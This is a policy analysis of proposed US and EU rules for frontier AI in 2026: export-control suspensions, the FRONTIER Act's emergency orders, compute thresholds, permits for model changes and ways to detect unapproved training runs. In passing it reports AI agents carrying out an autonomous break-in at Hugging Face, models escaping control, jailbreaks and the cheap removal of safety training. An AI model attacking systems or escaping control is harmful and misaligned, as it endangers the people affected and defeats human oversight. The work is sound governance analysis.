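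On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. In a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he based the decision on the export bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The phrase implies that the risk had fallen, but doesn't specify how far it had to fall. Lutnick also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," which is how an official might describe granting a license.

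Anthropic restored access on July 1, as it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Such a scale could eventually provide the criterion that was missing in June.

Mayer Brown suggests that the export bureau could instead publish a control on models with specified technical characteristics. Such a control would still rest on a disputed reading of export law, but developers could check their models against the published characteristics before launch.

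### Whether the review is licensing in practice

OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6. It showed the model to the government before launch. At the government's request, it released the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The limited release had lasted at least 12 days.

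By early August, the administration had reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* noted in mid-October that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether participating companies could share their models with foreign governments. As of December 4, 2026, no public text is known.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner writes that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together they do. The June suspension showed other companies what could happen if they refused a request. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is not among the president's opponents,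 made a similar complaint in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. It called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime."

The administration's main answer is the disclaimer in the order, which is narrower than it may appear because it limits only what Section 3 authorizes. The Commerce Department acted under export law, so the government can say its framework is voluntary while another agency imposes a license requirement. The legal distinction is fair, but it would not reassure a developer deciding whether to refuse a request.

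The critics are right about the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. For almost three weeks, Anthropic faced a formal license requirement, not just a de facto one. OpenAI could legally have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone, but doing so would have been very risky. It is less certain that the government now has a working system for the whole industry, since the best evidence comes from two companies in one month. Neither case involved permission to train. The June 12 letter disrupted work inside Anthropic because foreign employees lost access to the models, but it did not prohibit the company from training new ones.

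The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but it is more concerned that nobody can check the reasons. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and wanted to designate the company a supply chain risk. When the standard is secret, outsiders can't easily tell a security decision from retaliation. Conner also imagines a president approving early access for one political party but not the other before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the order's text would not prevent it.

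Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic likewise said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Several bills would create such a power without requiring developers to get permission first.

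### The FRONTIER Act's independent verifiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, is the most detailed of these bills. It would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This is close to the New York and Illinois rule, but the penalty of $10,000 a day is ten times as high. As in those states, officials could not refuse the statement on the grounds that a model was dangerous.

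Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The new firm in the earlier example has no revenue, so it would not need a verifier.

A verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. This criterion is published but vague. A company could defend a more dangerous model by arguing that it was also more useful, and the bill includes no method for comparing a medical advance with a chance of mass deaths.

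The verifier would report to the company and the government at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the verifier another seven to say whether that was enough. A 90-day training run could begin and end between two regular reports, so the bill would require an extra report within seven days if the verifier concluded that its earlier approval no longer held, and the government could order an assessment at any time. The assessments would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

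A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, but not if it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a good incentive to report problems. But the bill also protects them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so losing the license would be the main penalty for a careless assessment. A critical report would not stop a model by itself. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

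### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, but only if there were a "present or impending" risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident would also have to involve a model's help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

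The secretary would begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the secretary would normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step in an urgent case. The order would take effect on delivery and cover modified versions of the model. It would also cover any later model that learned substantially from the original model's outputs, so the developer could not evade the order by distilling the model.

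The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the department would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the government would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order and share the information it had relied on. A provisional order would last no more than 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding.

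Suppose the government delivers a provisional order on March 1 and the developer requests a hearing on March 11. The department has until April 10 to decide, and the order lapses on April 15 unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order issued that day would last until July 14. The government could therefore stop a training run for 135 days, longer than many training runs last, before it had to renew the order.

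Courts could review the government's reasons only after a final order, except for claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. A suspension as short as the one in June could therefore end without ordinary court review. Even so, Anthropic would have been better off under this bill. The government would have had to describe the acts or circumstances that created the risk, give the conditions for lifting the order and notify Congress within three days. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is accurate, the risk also seems unlikely to have met the standard.

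The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is meant to prevent improvised measures like the June letter, but it may not prevent all of them. The Commerce Department based the letter on the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. A future administration could say its concern was espionage, not catastrophe, and leave a court to decide whether that was the real reason.

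Violating an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, about the same as leaving the cluster in the earlier example idle. The company might therefore save little money by stopping, but anyone who willfully violated the order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including any requirement to get approval before training or release as a way of reducing catastrophic risk. If the bill passed in this form, Congress would be relying on emergency orders, and no state could introduce its own permit system for training runs.

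### Other proposals for stopping a model

Anthropic's draft bill would involve a court much earlier. Before a restriction took effect, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is the same scale of harm as in the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval first would protect developers better against a mistaken or political order, but it could take longer. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours when the evidence is clear. Getting that evidence may be the greater obstacle, since the government would probably depend on the developer for much of it.

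The AI Kill Switch Act, Lieu and Moran's bill, would apply only once a system was in commercial use. It might let the government shut down a widely used chatbot that had begun attacking other computers, but it would not cover a dangerous model still in training. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have also been working on a Senate draft. Because they are two Republicans and a Democrat, their draft may be more likely than most to survive a change in control of Congress.

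### Permission compared with a power to stop

These powers differ most in who has to make the case, and in what happens while the decision is pending.

| Power | Who must show what | What happens before a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permit to train | Developer must show that the risk is acceptable | No training |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | NSA decides whether the model is covered; participation is voluntary | Developer may release, at some risk of retaliation |
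| Export-control letter of June 12 | Commerce Department asserted a security risk, without details | License requirement applied at once |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Secretary makes a preliminary determination, then defends it if the developer requests a hearing | Model continues until the order arrives, then stops for up to 45 days |
| Anthropic's draft | Government must persuade a federal judge of an imminent risk | Model continues |

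A power to stop a model would burden developers much less than a permit system. Most training runs would never be ordered to stop, and a slow or understaffed agency would not delay the industry. Officials could also act on real events, such as an agent's attempt to escape, instead of forecasts about a model that has not been trained.

The drawback is that officials have to learn of the danger in time. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control after learning enough to believe one had occurred. A verifier would have another 72 hours to refer an imminent risk after identifying it. Even if the verifier identified the risk immediately, six days could pass before it alerted the secretary. In July, OpenAI took nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face to connect its own agents to the attack, so an emergency order would have come too late to prevent it.

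The break-in might not have justified an order anyway. It involved an autonomous cyberattack and a failure of control, but there is no sign that it threatened over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people. The reporting rule would have been more useful. Unlike California's law, the bill would require a report for any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was harmed. If OpenAI's model was large enough to be covered and the events of May counted as a loss of control, officials could have known of the problem several weeks before the attack.

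Emergency powers also do little about a risk that is serious but not imminent. In the earlier cost example, a 60-day review was worthwhile if the chance of a $100 billion loss was above 1.2%. If officials put the chance at 2% for a run that begins next month, a permitting authority could ask for better safeguards before it starts, but a Secretary of Commerce would struggle to call that risk present or impending. A judge would probably want stronger evidence too.

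Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act covers the development stage, but its unclear wording on unfinished training runs could weaken an emergency order. A developer could argue that a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations so far is not yet a frontier model, and that the secretary therefore can't suspend the run.

A law could combine the two powers, using permits for risks that officials can foresee from the application and emergency orders for risks that appear later. Even a strict permit system would need the emergency power, because an authority that approved a run in March might learn in May that the developer's containment had failed.

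### The September accord and the new Congress

While these bills were pending, the administration turned to voluntary commitments. On September 29, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Each company agreed to strengthen its internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding," according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord gives the government no power to approve or stop a model, though it leaves open the possibility that Congress could later turn these steps into law.

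Some of the companies were already doing parts of what they promised. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the government should rely so heavily on companies to police themselves after the recent hacking incidents. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, the accord's auditors would not need a government license, and the announced steps do not require them to warn officials of imminent danger.

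On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the accord's signatories and set deadlines. By December 31, the companies are to form internal teams, hire the outside auditors and announce how they will stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They have until January 31, 2027, to put in place minimum standards for internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These are the accord's first checkable deadlines, but the companies would write the standards themselves.

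The January deadline falls in the first month of the new Congress. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes them first, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Obernolte, a Republican, will then be in the minority. Democrats will be able to hold the hearings Conner called for on the June suspension and demand the unpublished framework. They will also have to choose between an emergency power with some Republican support and stricter plans, such as the Sanders–Casar bill, which the president, who opposes holding the industry back, would probably veto.

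## Keeping approval meaningful when models and methods change

A permit rule written for the models of 2027 could fail by 2029 even if every developer complies with it. As training methods improve, a model below the compute threshold may become as dangerous as those the legislature meant to regulate. A developer may also change an approved model so much that the authority's review no longer applies. Revising the rule can fix an outdated threshold, but the permit should include conditions on later changes to the model.

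### Following the frontier or following the danger

Suppose the largest training run today takes 10²⁷ FLOP, and developers need a permit for any run above a tenth of that, or 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run then grows fivefold a year. Meanwhile algorithmic efficiency triples every year. To keep covering runs close to the largest, regulators have to raise the threshold. To keep covering models as capable as today's 10²⁶ FLOP model, they have to lower it. After t years:

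threshold that follows the frontier = 10²⁶ × 5ᵗ

threshold that follows capability = 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest run | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Threshold that follows the frontier | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Threshold that follows capability | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

After two years, the thresholds differ by a factor of 225. A developer planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP then would need no permit under the rising threshold, because the largest run would be 250 times as big. But with two years of better methods, its model would be about as capable as one trained today with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a run of that size needs a permit today.

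A threshold meant to cover frontier models therefore needs the opposite revision from one meant to cover dangerous models. A model stops being a frontier model when enough better ones appear, but their appearance doesn't make it any safer. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon in 2026, an equally capable model could do so in 2028, when many more developers could afford to train one.

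But lowering the threshold would require startups and university groups to apply for permits. At the prices projected earlier for the end of 2028, a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $1.8 million, and one of 2.5 × 10²⁷ about $400 million.

Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold. Experience may show that the models it covers pose little risk, or falling costs may bring in so many small developers that oversight becomes too burdensome. Society may also get better at coping with attacks, so a hacking skill that alarmed officials in 2026 may matter less once companies have repaired the flaws it could exploit. Suppose better defenses double the capability society can tolerate each year, measured by the compute needed to reach it with today's methods. If training efficiency triples each year, the threshold should then fall by a third a year, reaching about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP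 after two years instead of 1.1 × 10²⁵ with no change in tolerance. Nobody has a good way to measure that tolerance, so the example only shows that the threshold need not fall as fast as efficiency rises.

The EU AI Act doesn't specify whether its compute threshold should rise or fall over time. *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art," in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements. Following the state of the art suggests raising the threshold, but algorithmic improvements are the usual reason for lowering it.

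### Who can change the threshold, and how quickly

A threshold fixed in statute is predictable for developers but hard to change. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations stays in force until the legislature amends it, although a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027. Congress may be even slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared a House committee in July 2026 and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte, who helped write the bills, called the process "frustratingly slow."

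The European Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act, which amends details of a law without the full legislative process. It consults experts from each member state, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The act takes effect only if neither objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three, according to *Article 97 exercise of the delegation*. They can reject the act but not rewrite it. They can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, but acts already in force would remain valid, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XI*. The power initially runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 97*.

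A change can therefore take effect three to six months after the Commission adopts it, but deciding to adopt one has taken much longer. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision that would also let developers rebut the presumption of risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and the consolidated text of July 27 still has the original threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

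American agencies usually change a rule by publishing a proposal, taking public comments and explaining the final version, which can take a year or more. Under the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives, a Commerce Department official would follow this procedure, reviewing the thresholds at least every two years and publishing the reasons for each decision. A new threshold would then take effect after at least 180 days. If the rulemaking took a year, the largest run in the example would grow about elevenfold before the change took effect.

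The bill's more basic flaw is that it allows the official only to raise the threshold, even though it requires the official to choose the one that best covers models presenting catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Congress would have to pass a new law if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, or if an increase turned out to be a mistake. The 180-day delay also makes little sense, because such delays normally give companies time to prepare for new duties, and an increase only removes duties.

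The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a completely new definition of an advanced system, perhaps one based on capability. But under the U.S. Senate text, the new definition would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which requires the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. This is hardly faster than passing another law. In the EU, by contrast, a revision takes effect unless the legislature objects. The bill's process would make elected politicians clearly responsible for every change, but a deadlock could keep an obsolete threshold in force for years.

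Automatic indexing writes the adjustment into the law as a formula. US merger law adjusts the minimum size of deals that companies must report every year in line with the national economy, and the figure rose from $50 million in 2001 to $126.4 million in 2025. Indexing a compute threshold to the size of training runs would be harder, because developers often keep that size secret, whereas official statisticians measure the economy. A permitting authority would know the size of the runs it had approved, but perhaps not of foreign ones. If the threshold followed the largest run, one company could also raise it for everyone by training an unusually large model. Using the average of the five largest runs and capping the yearly change would reduce that effect.

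A formula works less well for a threshold that follows capability, because somebody would have to judge which estimate of efficiency gains to use. Estimates range from twofold to sixfold a year, which after two years would lower a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to somewhere between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule. At the rates in the example, the largest run would grow about 78,000-fold and efficiency about 2,200-fold in the seven years before the Hawley–Blumenthal program expires, which would be far too late to keep the threshold current. The bill also requires an oversight plan that is updated every year to account for better algorithms, and this would be more useful.

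If a permit law expired during a political deadlock, developers could train any model without permission. A safer law would let only the threshold expire, after perhaps two years, and automatically replace it with a lower one unless the authority had set a new one. Developers would then have a reason to press for a prompt review.

| Method | Who decides | Likely time | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
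| Fixed statutory number | Legislature | Often years | Elected politicians vote on every change |
| EU delegated act | Commission | Three to six months after adoption | Parliament or Council can object or revoke the power |
| FRONTIER Act rulemaking | Commerce Department official | Perhaps 18 months | Public comments, published reasons and court challenges |
| Hawley–Blumenthal approval | Energy Secretary proposes; Congress and the president approve | Often years | Elected politicians approve every change |
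| Automatic indexing | Legislature chooses the formula once | Every year | Nobody has to defend a particular result |
| Expiry date | Legislature renews the rule or lets it lapse | On a set date | Forces a decision, but inaction can end the rule |

Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews combined with continuous assessment by regulators and expert groups. A sensible permit system would use a yearly formula to follow the frontier and let the authority depart from the formula in either direction if it published its reasons. The legislature could have three months to object, as in the EU.

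Any revision also needs a rule for runs in progress. If the threshold is lowered on day 30 of a 90-day run, stopping the run at once would punish a developer that had obeyed the law. The authority could instead let pre-training finish and require a permit before post-training begins.

### When an approved model changes

Revising the threshold doesn't address changes to a model that already has a permit. Suppose the authority approves a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A year later, the developer adds more reinforcement learning, gives the model new tools, runs it ten times as long on each problem, or publishes its weights. The law has to specify which of these is a material change, meaning one large enough to require a new review.

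The amount of compute used to change a model is a poor guide to whether the change is material. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish largely removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 70B using a single chip and less than $200. This took far less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the model. By contrast, much longer training on translation might hardly affect the model's risks.

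A better test is whether the change makes an assumption behind the approval false. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits of AI companies, because an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to treat the finding as void when a key assumption no longer holds, and regulators could do the same with permits.

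| Change | What the authority assumed | When the change is material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More post-training | A maximum amount of compute and a list of task types | The developer exceeds the maximum or adds a new type, such as hacking exercises |
| New tools | The model can act only through the listed tools | A new tool lets it act outside the company's systems |
| More inference compute | A maximum amount per task | The developer exceeds the highest level that testers tried |
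| Release of the weights | Only the developer holds copies | Always |

The limit on inference compute may matter most. If the trade-off described earlier holds, a tenfold increase in inference compute could improve a model's capabilities as much as a tenfold or larger increase in training compute. A developer could therefore make an approved model much more capable without further training. Testers should run the model with as much inference compute as the permit allows, even if the developer expects normal use to need far less.

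Such limits are easier to write than to enforce. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people run models, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But he assumed in this assessment that the company running the model cooperates. He rated none of the methods adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

The authority cannot undo the publication of weights in a later review, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. It should therefore require separate consent for publication and assume that some users will remove every safeguard.

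The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The definition is partly circular, since a developer would use it to decide whether a change requires a new assessment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. Because the definition covers only deployment, it also leaves out changes to a model that a company uses only for research, such as the reinforcement learning that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

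Even a good definition only helps if someone notices the change. Brundage and colleagues would check things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture periodically, with extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents. Software would continuously monitor things that can change overnight, such as the settings of an online service.

### The one-third rule

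Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model counts as the provider of the modified model, and takes on a developer's duties, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

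In the earlier example, the first company trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the second added 2 × 10²⁵. The limit is a third of the original compute, or 3 × 10²⁵, so the second company stays below it even though the total has passed 10²⁶. Oddly, if the second company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is only 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the same work makes it a provider.

The rule also allows larger modifications as models grow. A company modifying a 10²⁷ FLOP model could add 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 33 times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, before the test applied. Successive companies could add even more if each compared its work only with the model it had received. If three companies each added 30%, the final model would have taken 2.2 times the original compute without any of them passing one third.

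The one-third rule is a defensible compromise for the AI Act. It spares thousands of companies that make small adjustments from a developer's duties, while the original developer remains responsible for its own model. But it would be far too permissive as a permit law's main test of material change, because a company could remove a model's safeguards or teach it to hack with a tiny fraction of the original compute. A permit law could keep the rule as a backstop and require anyone who modifies a model to check whether the original permit's assumptions still hold.

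### Approving a plan for changes

If every material change required a full application, developers might delay useful improvements, including safety fixes. US medical device law has a partial solution. Since December 2022, the FDA has had explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make certain later changes to a device without a new application.

For devices that use AI, the FDA asks the manufacturer for a plan in which it describes the planned changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a program detects collapsed lungs in X-rays from two makes of scanner. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from a third make and release the new version if it still finds at least 95% of cases in a fixed test. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to keep the old version or file a new application.

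An AI developer could attach a similar plan to its application for a training run. The plan might allow up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of extra reinforcement learning on mathematics, along with fine-tuning to repair safety flaws. It would specify the tests for each new version and the results that would block its use, and require the developer to keep the previous version. Such a plan could also allow safety repairs that the Sanders–Casar pause might otherwise prevent through its ban on fine-tuning.

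The comparison works for small, specific changes but not for large ones. The FDA expects a device to stay within its intended use, and doctors can check whether a program has found a collapsed lung. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and training it for one can improve it at others. For example, training it to program may also make it better at hacking. The authority would need to test for abilities the developer never meant to add. An update can also make behavior worse, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

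### Approving limits before choosing a design

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can approve a site before anyone has chosen a reactor for it. The power company submits a plant parameter envelope, a set of limiting values for things like heat output, water use and radioactive releases. The company usually sets each value by comparing several designs and taking the most demanding figure. The commission then assesses whether the site could accommodate an imaginary plant with all those values. When the company picks a reactor, it has to show that the design fits within the envelope, and the commission reviews anything that doesn't.

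The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, used this procedure for its Clinch River site. It based the envelope on four small reactor designs and received an early site permit in 2019. It later chose a fifth design, which shows the advantage of approving limits instead of a particular design.

An authority could approve a data center and its containment for training runs before the developer has chosen a model or method. The approval might allow runs of up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 10,000 agents working at once, and forbid any connection to the live internet. Before each run, the developer would show that its plan fit these limits. The authority would not have to inspect the buildings and access controls again, so it could concentrate on the data, the training tasks and the model's likely abilities.

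A reactor's heat output and water use largely determine its demands on the site, but training compute is a less reliable guide to what the containment has to withstand. With efficiency tripling every year, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP two years from now would produce a model that would take 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match today. The Clinch River permit can last for 20 years, but an envelope for training might need renewal every six months. It should also lapse immediately if any model escapes from a test copy of the containment. An early site permit does not by itself allow a company to build and operate a reactor, since the design still needs its own safety review. Similarly, a data center permit should not by itself allow a training run.

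### Approving a class of runs

US environmental law has a procedure for activities that are too numerous to review one by one. Rain washes soil from thousands of construction sites into rivers, so the Environmental Protection Agency takes public comments and then publishes a general permit with standard conditions for these sites. A builder checks that its site qualifies, writes a plan for preventing pollution and files a notice. The builder can normally start work 14 days after the agency confirms that the notice is complete, unless the agency objects. The agency can also require an individual permit for a particular site. The general permit lasts no more than five years.

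A general permit could help an AI authority deal with the conflict between tying its thresholds to the frontier and tying them to danger. In the example, after two years, developers would need individual permits for runs above 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Runs between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP could qualify for a general permit, because their models would probably be well behind the largest the authority had already reviewed. Developers would have to meet fixed standards for security, testing and monitoring. The general permit would exclude training focused on hacking or dangerous viruses, and would not allow developers to publish the weights. The authority would have perhaps 30 days to demand a full application instead.

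This would save a lot of work, since 165 models are projected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, according to the projection cited earlier. But training runs are less alike than building sites, and the authority would have only the developer's forecast to tell them apart. Congress allows general permits for work in wetlands only if the activities are similar and cause minimal harm, both separately and together. If the authority refused a model in 2026 because it could help someone make a biological weapon, it could hardly allow an equally capable one through a general permit in 2028. The procedure would suit only types of run whose earlier models had proved manageable.

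The combined risk could also be large even if each run's risk is small. If each of 150 runs had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing serious harm, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one run would cause serious harm would be about 14%. The authority might therefore have to limit how many runs could use the general permit each year. Five years between renewals would be much too long, and a one-year term would let the authority tighten the conditions as it learned from incidents.

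## Detecting and stopping unapproved training runs

A permit system also has to detect and stop developers who train without applying, or who keep training after their permission runs out. These developers are easier to find because frontier training needs so many chips and so much power. At 40% utilization, about 32,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 90 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the same period needs a tenth as many chips and a tenth of the power.

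A developer could use fewer chips and less power by training for longer. Spread over a year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts, though competitors' methods would improve a lot in the meantime.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of international AI agreements into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure that new chips go only to those sites, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. A national authority would face the same tasks. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds fall.

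### Unapproved runs in known data centers

A large AI company could carry out an unapproved training run in an existing data center rather than in a secret building. With 100,000 chips, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days using a third of them, and the site would look no different from outside.

The authority would start with the developer's own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the UK had all relied on developers' figures, without an independent technical way to check them. Officials can at least test whether the figures add up. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes "compute accounting," in which a company shows that its declared work uses the full capacity of its data centers, leaving none for a secret run.

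Officials would need records from the chips themselves to tell whether a company has left a training run out of its declared total. At 40% utilization, 100,000 chips perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If a company with 100,000 chips declares only 2 × 10²⁶, the missing 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations are enough for an unapproved run. But an honest company would declare the same total if its chips reached only 26% utilization, which is within the normal range.

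Belfield describes a way to get some of this evidence without seeing what a company is computing. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with something else. If a company is secretly using a third of the chips it has declared idle, ten random puzzles have a 98% chance of reaching at least one of the chips in use.

Cloud providers already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, because they need the information for billing. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would be hard for a provider to miss. Signs such as power use and network traffic can also indicate what the chips are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that used such signs to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their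 work.

Even if no one disguised a training run, detection software would raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 large jobs are AI training, and the software correctly classifies 95% of both training jobs and other jobs. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. Officials would then have to compare the training jobs with the list of permits.

A cloud provider can monitor only its own customers, and a company with its own data centers may not use a provider. A customer can also divide a run among several providers so that none of them sees a large total. If identity checks establish who ultimately owns each account, the authority could add up an owner's chip-hours across providers. It could also use that total to check a developer's report of a run at several sites.

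*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a cluster's network connections and records the traffic for later checks. This would make it harder for a company to falsify its records, but the proposal does not cover finding undeclared clusters.

Inspectors can count chips, copy records and interview staff. Ansari considers inspections ready to use but too labor-intensive for continuous monitoring. If inspectors arrive at random four times a year on average, there is a 37% chance that no visit falls within a given 90-day run, although they may find traces of it later. Inspectors also have to give little warning, or the company can hide the evidence.

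Employees may be the only people who know that a run in an ordinary data center has no permit. The US Senate has passed a bill that would protect people who report chip smuggling from retaliation and give them 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. A permit law could use similar rewards but would need a much shorter deadline, since 60 days is two-thirds of the length of the run in the example.

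### Finding hidden chips

Factories are the easiest place to start tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. An authority that cooperated with these companies could register every new AI chip before it was sold.

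Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from Epoch AI that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but matched only about 3 million to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. About 3% of those would be enough for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, if one developer could get hold of them.

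Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. A single owner could use that many chips for four such runs at once, but the smuggled chips probably went to many different buyers.

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a coded signal from a server whose location is known. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

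The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported AI chips have some protection against diversion. This could be a location signal, but Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would also be enough, even if announced in advance. The version Rehman quotes covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not help locate chips for an unapproved run in the United States.

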